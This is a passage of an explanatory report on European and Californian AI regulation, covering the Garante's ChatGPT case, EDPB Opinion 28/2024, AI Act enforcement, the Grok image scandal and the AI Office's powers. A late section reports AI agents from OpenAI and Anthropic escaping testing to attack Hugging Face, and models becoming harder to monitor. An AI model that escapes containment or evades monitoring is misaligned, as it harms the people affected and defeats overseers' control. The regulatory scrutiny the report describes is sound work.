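OpenAI was an American company with no European office at the time, but the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. OpenAI argued that it came under the law only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT. The Garante answered that the company's decision to offer the service counts, and that OpenAI made that decision when it launched ChatGPT worldwide on 30 November 2022.

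### Nine conditions

After a video meeting with OpenAI's managers, the Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend its order if the company met nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April. The table groups the conditions and gives OpenAI's response, as described in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

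| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain the use of data in training, to non-users too, and show users the notice before they register | Published a policy on training and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Added forms for objecting and opting out |
| Let people correct false data about themselves, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | Said it was still researching correction; accepted requests by email or form |
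| Stop relying on the user contract as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interest |
| Screen users by their stated age | Asked new users for a birth date, refused those under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May, to start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an outside firm that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie |
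| Run a public information campaign by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without agreeing the content first |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that EU citizens also gained a form to refuse the use of their data in training, so the effect went beyond Italy. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. That is hard to prove in general, but OpenAI confirmed to the Garante that non-users had no way to opt out until the authority intervened.

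The Italian authority achieved least on correcting errors about people. OpenAI later explained that it tries to fix a reported error by further training and, if that fails, blocks the person's information from appearing in answers. Blocking an answer leaves the model itself unchanged, as the privacy group noyb has also objected.

### The taskforce and Opinion 28/2024

Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, each member state's privacy authority could act separately. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened inquiries that spring. On 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, set up a ChatGPT taskforce to help them exchange information and coordinate, but the taskforce could not decide cases.

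The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce published preliminary views in May 2024. It treated collecting training data, training the model and handling users' prompts as separate stages, each needing its own legal justification. It rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the rules. It considered warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes helpful, but not enough to meet the law's accuracy requirement.

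The EDPB's fuller answer came out of a dispute over Meta. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded the company to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and then asked the EDPB for an opinion on the general questions. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024.

One question was whether the GDPR still applies to a finished model. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that its model is not a database, only numbers that predict the next word, and that personal data should count as "dematerialised" once converted for training. Hamburg's privacy authority took a similar view that July. The EDPB did not accept this view as a general rule. Under its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training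 set, or that ordinary queries could produce it, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, and at how well the model withstands known attacks, such as attempts to make it reproduce training text or reveal whether a given person's data was used.

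A second question was when legitimate interest can justify training. The opinion uses a test with three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, so the developer has to consider whether it could reach the same goal with less personal data or none.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's. This depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect such a use, given where they posted the information and what the developer told them.

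A developer can strengthen its case on the third step, the balancing of interests, by removing identifying details, leaving out sensitive sources or offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. The opinion does not apply the test to any company. Much of the outcome depends on the balancing, so two authorities could follow the opinion faithfully and disagree about the same model.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to retrain or even delete it, much as the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its facial recognition software. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer obtained the training data.

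The process changed Meta's conduct. The company resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the model's output, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

### Dangers outside a privacy mandate

The Garante's nine conditions did not address GPT-4's capabilities, except for what it might say to a child or about a real person. A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and the risk of losing control of it are outside a privacy authority's mandate. Such an authority could act after an attack exposed personal data, but it would address the leak, not the model's ability to cause it.

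Under the anonymity test, whether the GDPR applies to a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. If a developer removed enough personal data from its training text for the model to meet the EDPB's standard, the GDPR would no longer apply to the model itself, though it would still cover personal data that users typed in. The model could be just as good at writing malicious code as before. A small model that recites people's home addresses because its training text was badly cleaned would remain under the authority's control.

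In March 2023 the EU's AI Act was still a draft and its AI Office did not exist. The Garante already had authority over data protection, and it used that authority to take ChatGPT, the best-known AI product, off the Italian market with an order signed by one person.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced a €15 million fine on 20 December, three days after the EDPB adopted its opinion. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

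The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI first drafted the relevant assessments in February 2023, almost three months after the launch. Its privacy policy was available only in English and did not mention training. The company had no age checks, had reported the March bug to Ireland's authority but not to Italy's, and had not run the agreed campaign. Accuracy was one of the original grounds, and the one closest to how a language model works, but the judgment on OpenAI's appeal does not list it among the violations behind the fine.

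OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" (AP, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The fine was €15 million, compared with the €20 million that the Garante had imposed on Clearview AI. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

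The court considered only whether the Garante still had authority over the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a main or only establishment in the EU deals with a single lead authority on processing that affects several countries. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante charged the company. The Garante accepted that it had lost authority over continuing violations and referred to the Irish authority the question of whether legitimate interest could justify training. It continued to handle the violations it considered finished, such as the failure to report the bug within 72 hours.

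The judge rejected that division. A 2019 EDPB opinion stated that pending cases pass to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made its final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only continuing violations, but the text says that it "mainly" concerns them. The judge added that competence should not depend on classifying the violations, because that would mean examining the merits before settling who may hear the case. Other national authorities had already sent Ireland their files on OpenAI.

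This gives companies and regulators a clear rule, but it has a serious drawback. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis by legal scholars, doubts that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If it can't, no authority can, and a company under investigation could escape a fine by opening an office in another EU country before the decision. The analysis treats the question as unsettled and suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may need to decide it. The judgment looks weakest on Ireland's power over the launch period, because the court explained why the Garante had to hand over the case but not what the Irish authority could then do with it.

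When the ruling came out, the Garante had not seen the reasoning and could not yet say whether it would appeal. The Cross-Border Data Forum counted the fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of generative AI.

The judge noted that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures when another country's authority leads the case. The Garante could therefore still issue an order like the one it issued against OpenAI in March 2023, though the GDPR limits such measures to three months.

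### Companies without a European office

In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular, what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

OpenAI had met the regulator within a week and negotiated its return. DeepSeek did not, and its ban was still in force in March 2026. But the order covers only the company's data processing, so people in Italy can still download DeepSeek's published models and run them themselves. About a dozen European authorities are also investigating the company. On the Court of Rome's reasoning, DeepSeek could halt all those cases by opening a recognised establishment in one EU country.

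The Garante has kept fining companies in the same position. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. On 3 July 2026 it ruled against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. According to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, the company had no EU establishment but had offered its service in Italian since April 2024, and its privacy notice stayed in English for more than a year. According to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*, the fine was €158,000, far less than Luka's or OpenAI's.

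### AgID and ACN instead of the Garante

The AI Act required each member state to name authorities to enforce it. In March 2024 Stanzione wrote to the Italian parliament and government to propose the Garante. The bill the cabinet approved the following month named two agencies instead, and parliament adopted that choice in Law 132 of 23 September 2025. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which runs the state's digital programmes, approves the outside assessors that check some high-risk systems. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is the market surveillance authority and can inspect and punish companies. Financial supervisors have that role for AI in their own sector, and the Garante keeps its powers under privacy law.

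The Garante's main argument was its independence. Parliament elects its four members for a single seven-year term, and the GDPR forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The prime minister appoints the head of ACN and directs national cybersecurity policy, and AgID also answers to the government. Independence matters most where the state uses AI, for example when police want facial recognition software. The AI Act requires the authority supervising police, border and court systems to meet the independence standards of a data protection authority, and the European Commission reminded Italy of this in its comments on the bill. The Garante also had experience, as the first regulator in Europe to restrict ChatGPT.

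There were also good arguments for the agencies. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and checking a system's technical documentation or its resistance to attack is closer to ACN's work than to a privacy lawyer's. The Garante protects one fundamental right, while an AI authority also has to consider physical safety and the needs of industry. Ministers who saw AI as a matter of economic and security policy had reason to want agencies they could direct. The Garante is not free of party politics either, since the parties in parliament choose its members.

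The argument about independence seems stronger for police and border systems than for machine components that contain AI, and Italy could have divided the work on that basis. The 2023 order is the best evidence for the Garante's case, because a deputy prime minister publicly objected to it and it stayed in force until the regulator was satisfied. An agency whose head depends on the prime minister would have found it harder to keep the order in force. Italy's choice did not affect frontier models, which the AI Office supervises.

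The Garante still has a role in AI policy, although it is not one of Italy's designated AI authorities. In May 2026 it warned Myndoor, an Italian start-up whose software analyses workers' messages for signs of stress, that employers might learn things about individual employees that they have no right to know. Cyber Security 360's *ChatGPT Enterprise e IA generativa in azienda* reports that the Garante cited the AI Act alongside privacy and labour law.

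Other Italian regulators may also have to consult the Garante. The competition authority, which enforces consumer law, fined the road-toll company Telepass €2 million for not telling customers that it shared their data with insurers. Sarzana (2026), in *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione*, reports that Italy's highest civil court ruled against the competition authority in June 2026 because it had not consulted the Garante first. No statute expressly required this, but the court derived the duty from the EU treaty principle of sincere cooperation. The competition authority may go ahead if the Garante does not reply within a reasonable time. The same principle would probably oblige ACN to consult the Garante before it punishes a company over an AI system that processes personal data.

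## Who supervises AI under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities, which each of the 27 governments chooses. Italy, for example, passed over its privacy authority. Before any government had to choose, committees of the European Parliament spent seven months disputing who should handle the bill. By late 2026, several governments still had no authority in place, and the EU had moved part of the supervision to Brussels.

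### Seven committees and one bill

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It modelled much of the text on product safety law, under which manufacturers check their goods against legal requirements, attach a CE mark and are subject to inspection. This approach suited Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which was to lead the work alone. But the bill also covered police facial recognition and software that assesses asylum seekers, which are subjects for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Several committees objected to IMCO's sole leadership, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), and by mid-October Parliament had not started negotiating.

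In the US House, the parliamentarian would have chosen the lead committee soon after a member introduced the bill. In the European Parliament, the committee chairs first try to agree among themselves in the Conference of Committee Chairs. If they fail, the leaders of the political groups decide in the Conference of Presidents. In June 2022, the group leaders confirmed the industry committee's lead on a semiconductor law after a disagreement with the legal affairs and internal market committees, according to Agence Europe's *Chips Act, European Parliament Conference of Presidents confirms Industry and Research Committee*. They had ended the dispute over the AI Act on 1 December 2021 by splitting the lead between the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees, as Table.Media reported the next day.

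Five more committees, covering legal affairs, industry, culture, environment and transport, had smaller, advisory roles (European Parliament minutes, 2022). Lead committees can normally reject an adviser's amendments, but the legal affairs and industry committees had exclusive competence on a few articles, so the lead committees, IMCO and LIBE, had to accept their amendments to those articles without a vote. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the legal affairs committee had exclusive competence over human oversight of high-risk systems, the information that users of those systems must receive, the labelling of chatbots and deepfakes, and voluntary codes of conduct. The industry committee had it over accuracy, cybersecurity and help for small companies.

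The finished Act combines the interests of both lead committees. Its conformity assessments, CE marks and market surveillance authorities follow the EU's rules on toys and lifts, which are IMCO's field. Parliament, with LIBE co-leading, added several bans that the Commission had not proposed, including bans on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and on building face databases by scraping the web, as Clearview AI did. It also required public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had versions of two supervision provisions that look like LIBE's work, the special rule for police and border systems and the access rights of fundamental rights bodies. Parliament kept both.

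In 2020 Parliament set up a panel much like the select committee that some US senators want. The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age could study AI but not amend bills. It finished in March 2022, just as work on the Act was speeding up, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022). Its chairman, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, became LIBE's lead negotiator on the Act. Whatever the panel had learned reached the bill largely through him and other members who sat on the legislative committees.

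The group leaders' decision also became a precedent. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) used the seven-month delay as an example of what Parliament wanted to avoid. When the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, the committees again disputed who should lead, but Parliament confirmed the joint arrangement within a month (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*). This fits well with David King's account of Congress, in which one referral settles the next. IMCO and LIBE approved the amendments together on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9 (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*).

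### How the Act divides the work

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, such as GPT-5, and a system is a product built on a model, such as ChatGPT or a recruiter's screening tool. The Commission's AI Office supervises models. National authorities supervise systems, with several exceptions, which the 2026 Digital Omnibus widened to put more systems under the AI Office.

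| What needs supervising | Who supervises it | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including frontier models | AI Office | 88 |
| Systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions | 75 |
| Systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office, with exceptions | 75 |
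| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Normally the existing authority for that product | 74(3) |
| High-risk systems that banks and insurers use in financial services | Financial supervisors | 74(6) |
| High-risk systems for policing, borders, courts and elections | The data protection authority, or another body that is equally independent | 74(8) |
| Systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | 74(9) |
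| Most other systems | National market surveillance authority | 70 and 74 |

A government may name several market surveillance authorities, but it must make one of them the single point of contact, as *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) explains. That authority deals with the EU institutions and the other member states on behalf of the rest.

Article 74(8) gives privacy authorities a weaker claim than it may appear to, because a government that wants to avoid its privacy authority can set up another body that is just as independent.

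By November 2024 governments also had to list the equality bodies, ombudsmen and others that may obtain documents under Article 77. Bulgaria listed nine, Portugal 14, Slovakia two and Spain 22, according to Euronews (2025), while Italy and Hungary missed the deadline. The numbers differ partly because the Act does not say exactly which bodies qualify.

Under the original Article 77, an equality body could ask a company for its documents and then inform the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead sends the request to that authority, which must answer without undue delay. It also adds a duty of cooperation, and the equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to question companies directly. But the equality body now depends on another authority to obtain the documents, and in a country that has not named one, it has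 nobody to ask. This will start to matter in practice in December 2027, when the duties on most high-risk systems begin.

### Telecoms regulators, privacy authorities and a new agency

In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members are the national privacy authorities, argued in its Statement 3/2024 that governments should choose those authorities to supervise the AI systems used by police, border authorities and courts that Article 74(8) covers. It also asked governments to consider them for the Act's other high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, especially where those uses affect people's personal data, and to make them the single point of contact. Its main reasons were that privacy authorities are fully independent, that they already assess how software affects people's rights, and that companies would otherwise have two regulators asking about the same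 data. It also said that the authorities would need more staff and money.

Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) lists nine countries that had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, or proposed to, by April 2026: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. Several telecoms regulators already have experience of market surveillance, because they take unsafe or non-compliant radio equipment off the market. Telecoms regulators also have fewer disputes with technology companies than privacy authorities do, which probably appealed to ministers worried about investment.

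Germany had the most open conflict. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, a draft law of September 2025 made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, the main market surveillance authority and left specialist regulators in charge of their own fields. Federal and state privacy authorities had claimed that role in May 2024. They objected most strongly to the draft's plan for a separate chamber inside the Network Agency to supervise AI used in policing, border control and the courts, because they read Article 74(8) of the Act as giving them that job.

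The article allows another body, so the dispute depends on whether that chamber is independent enough. The agency falls under a federal ministry. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had not given the agency the independence EU law requires of an energy regulator. That ruling concerned different legislation, but it gives the privacy authorities a reason to doubt that a new chamber there would be independent of the government whose police it supervised. Hiring software is a harder case than police systems because it always uses personal data, yet most of the Act's requirements for it concern accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

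Ireland divided the work among existing regulators. It named eight authorities at first and seven more on 16 September 2025, according to *Ready, Set, Regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). They include the Data Protection Commission, the media regulator, the Workplace Relations Commission, the Health and Safety Authority and a marine survey office. Each knows its own industry, but a company that sells one tool to hospitals, employers and bus operators might have to deal with several of them. The fifteen formed a committee to coordinate, and the government planned a national AI Office to keep them consistent. Ireland's system looked especially important because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. The Omnibus has since given the AI Office in Brussels supervision of most of the chatbots that those companies build on their own models.

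Spain founded a new agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act was final. It is the closest Europe has to a national regulator solely for AI. A Spanish draft law of March 2025 still left AI systems for biometrics and border control to the privacy authority, those used in courts to the judiciary's governing council, and those used in elections to the electoral board. The new agency gave companies an obvious place to start but did not remove the overlap between regulators.

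### Late governments

Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A month later, only seven of the 27 had done so, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). Belgium, France, Germany and Italy were among those that missed the deadline. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), 31 civil society groups protested that rights under the Act would stay "hollow promises" and accused the Commission of encouraging the delay.

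Sixteen states had still not fully complied fifteen months after the deadline, the Commission confirmed to Politico, according to a November 2026 article in the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no designated authority. The other ten had made provisional choices that needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start legal proceedings against the governments concerned.

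The delay also gave companies more time. The preamble to the Omnibus lists the late appointment of national authorities and the late standards among the reasons for postponing the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on standards being ready, so companies should not count on another extension. But national authorities have been responsible for enforcing the Act's bans on certain practices since 2025 and its transparency rules since August 2026, whether or not their governments had appointed them.

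### Grok and the undressed photographs

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the images showed children. Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had merged with X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X restricted the feature in mid-January, after regulators had begun to act.

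| Body | Case opened (2026) | Law | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | 12 January | Online Safety Act | Did X assess the risk of illegal images and protect British users from them? |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU? |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy authority | 3 February | UK data protection law | Did X and xAI use people's photographs lawfully? |
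| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 17 February | GDPR | Did X use the personal data of people in the EU lawfully? |

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, Ireland's media regulator normally supervises platforms based in Dublin, including X's European company, but only the Commission can enforce the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to society. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) treats the case as an example of the Commission applying older digital laws to AI before it had powers under the AI Act. On privacy, Ireland's Data Protection Commission led on behalf of the EU under the one-stop-shop rule, which was also the reason Italy's Garante had lost its case against OpenAI.

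Even with four investigations of one feature, each law left something out. The DSA covers how a platform manages its risks, so the many small "nudification" apps and websites, which exist only to undress people in photographs, escape its strictest duties. Ofcom's powers mainly concern services where users share content, and it said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app. Privacy law covers any photograph of a real person, but an authority has to prove unlawful processing company by company. An EU directive of 2024 will require every state to make it a crime to produce and share such images, but it targets the person who shares them, not the maker of the tool.

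The AI Act itself offered surprisingly little help. It did not ban Grok's feature or place it in any high-risk category. Its requirement to label the fake photographs would not apply until August 2026, and a label would not help a woman whose colleagues are looking at a fake nude picture of her.

Parliament and the member governments filled this gap by adding a ban to the Omnibus, which the Commission had not included in its proposal. The amended Article 5 has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or launch a system in either of two situations:

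1. The system's purpose is to make such material.
2. Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the company has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it.

The second situation is the relevant one for a general chatbot like Grok. Neither an isolated failure nor the mere ability to draw a human body breaks the law. An investigator would have to show that users could reliably obtain the images and that the company's precautions fell short of current practice. The preamble's examples of precautions include refusal training, output filters and ways to detect abuse. It also takes account of how a company releases its system, so the maker of an open model would not have to do everything that a company running its own chatbot can do. The ban also applies to users, but only when they set out to make such images. The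 ban does not cover cartoons or clearly impossible bodies.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Which authority enforces the ban will depend on the system at fault. The AI Office would handle Grok, because companies in the same group made the model and the chatbot and because X is a very large platform. A national authority would handle a small nudification app built on someone else's model, but in November six countries had no such authority. The ban may therefore be hardest to enforce against the apps that did most to create demand for it.

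The Omnibus also prevents the Commission from using information it obtained under the DSA in an AI Act case, or the reverse, unless the company agrees. This protects companies from being fined under one law because of documents they handed over under the other. But if X refused, the AI Office might have to ask it again for evidence that other Commission officials already have.

### What the AI Office can do

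The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 as part of its own administration. The Omnibus enlarged the office's authority over AI systems, but CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, certain high-risk uses, and systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. Where the AI Office has sole authority, a national authority that sees a problem can only ask it to act. The office has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it won't.

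The Commission supervises ChatGPT under two laws. It has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA, so one team supervises its risks to users, elections and minors, while the AI Office supervises the model and the chatbot under the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who argues that both laws are needed because the DSA does not regulate how a company builds or trains a model. Böswald thinks the main remaining gap is in how the Commission itself is organised, and recommends that the two teams link their risk assessments.

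Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026. A case could develop in four steps:

- The AI Office asks the company for documents and information.
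- If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or to the source code.
- It can then require the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to hand over information or give access can also lead to a fine.

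The AI Office can recall a model, a power that no US federal body in the earlier sections has. This power applies mostly after release, and the Act does not require a company to get the office's approval before putting a frontier model on sale.

Few people are available to use these powers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission was hiring. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, and that the office appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead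 scientific adviser. The Commission also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Such channels matter because a unit of this size has to rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. In November several civil society groups, including The Future Society, made this criticism in an open letter with researchers and two members of the European Parliament. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. Axel Voss, the German conservative who handled the Act for the legal affairs committee in 2022, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. EU lawmakers had seen the problem too. The Omnibus tells the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent experts, but sets no number and leaves the budget for later.

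A second concern is that the AI Office, unlike an independent privacy authority, answers to commissioners who also negotiate trade with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A commissioner worried about tariffs could slow a case against OpenAI without breaking any rule on independence. In September 2026 experts called for a separate European digital agency to close the enforcement gap, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). Such an agency would be further from trade policy. But EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency, so ministers and lawmakers would have to define its powers narrowly or change the treaties.

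### Anthropic, OpenAI and the research exemption

The AI Office's first major test began before it had its new powers. OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the Commission about their models' break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, convened the scientific panel. The AI Office then followed the panel's advice and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

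The formal proceedings that the Commission planned for December could slip to January, according to Bloomberg. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence is the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act, which covers testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended its models to attack Hugging Face.

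A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico read the Act differently. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes practical sense because an escaped model can harm people whether or not it was on sale. But the exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, and an escape is not a commercial decision. A court could well find that the official's reading adds a condition the legislators did not write.

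The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a less direct argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and under the Act's preamble they should do so throughout a model's life. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that life begins at the start of the main training run. OpenAI and Anthropic already sold such models in Europe and had signed the Commission's code of practice on them. On this view, the exemption covers an experiment but does not excuse a company whose general precautions were too weak to contain it. This argument looks more promising than the official's because it does not treat an escape as a product launch. The AI Office would still have to connect the failed test to the company's duties for models it had released.

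Part of the OpenAI case may not depend on either argument. One of the two models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face was Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU during the test, the exemption for models not yet on the market would not cover it, even if it covered the other model.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also object that the incidents they disclosed in July happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine model makers. EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the conduct. The Commission can reply that the duties themselves had applied for almost a year, and that weak precautions that continued after 2 August are a separate violation. It would then need evidence of what the companies did after that date, which may explain why the AI Office asked them how their safety practices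 had changed.

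## California's privacy agency and its missing frontier regulator

The EU put frontier models under an office inside the European Commission. California, home to most of the leading American developers, nearly created its own such office in 2024, but legislators removed it from the bill before the final vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The following year, 18 legislators told the state's privacy agency that it had no authority over AI, and Newsom pressed it to narrow its rules. At least six state bodies now have some responsibility for AI, but none of them has frontier models as its main job.

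### The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 by approving Proposition 24. The measure required the agency to write rules "governing access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of automated decision-making technology. It also required the agency to make businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk complete risk assessments and yearly cybersecurity audits. Proposition 24 did not define automated decision-making technology or mention AI, so the agency had to decide how much AI the term covered.

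The California Privacy Protection Agency published a formal draft in November 2024 and defended it in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024). The draft applied to software that replaced human judgement and to software that substantially helped a person decide, such as by producing a score that a manager relied on heavily. It covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care, as well as the profiling of workers, students and people in public places, advertising based on people's behaviour, and the use of personal data to train some AI systems. Businesses would have had to notify people, let many of them opt out, and explain how the software had reached its result.

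Fourteen Assembly members and four senators objected to the privacy agency's AI rulemaking, according to the National Law Review's *CA Legislators Charge That Privacy Agency AI Rulemaking Is Beyond Its Authority* (2025). The California legislators (2025) wrote that the agency "does not have authority to regulate any AI" under Proposition 24 or any other law. They also resented a board member's suggestion that the legislature could not make adequate AI policy itself.

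The objectors were right that voters had not given the agency authority over AI as such. But software that rejects a loan applicant makes an automated decision whether or not it uses AI, so their objection did not apply to the core of the draft. It was stronger against the provision on training, because a company training a model has not yet decided anything about anyone. For behavioural advertising, the objection's strength was somewhere in between, since Proposition 24 does mention profiling. The legislature can amend Proposition 24 only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy, which made it hard for the objectors to remove the agency's power by statute.

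Newsom, who appoints two of the agency's five board members, including the chair, wrote to the board on 23 April 2025. He was concerned that the rules could stifle innovation and drive AI companies out of the state, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* called the letter unusual.

The agency retreated within weeks to a May draft that covered only technology that would "replace or substantially replace human decision-making", as Mondaq reports. The draft also dropped the references to AI and behavioural advertising, according to the law firm Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. The board approved the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new regulations, gave final approval in September. The rules took effect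 on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

The final rules do not cover software if a human decision-maker understands its score, weighs it against other information and has the authority to overrule it. A manager who approves every result without looking at it does not meet that test. Colorado's rules can also cover a ranking that a hiring manager merely looks at.

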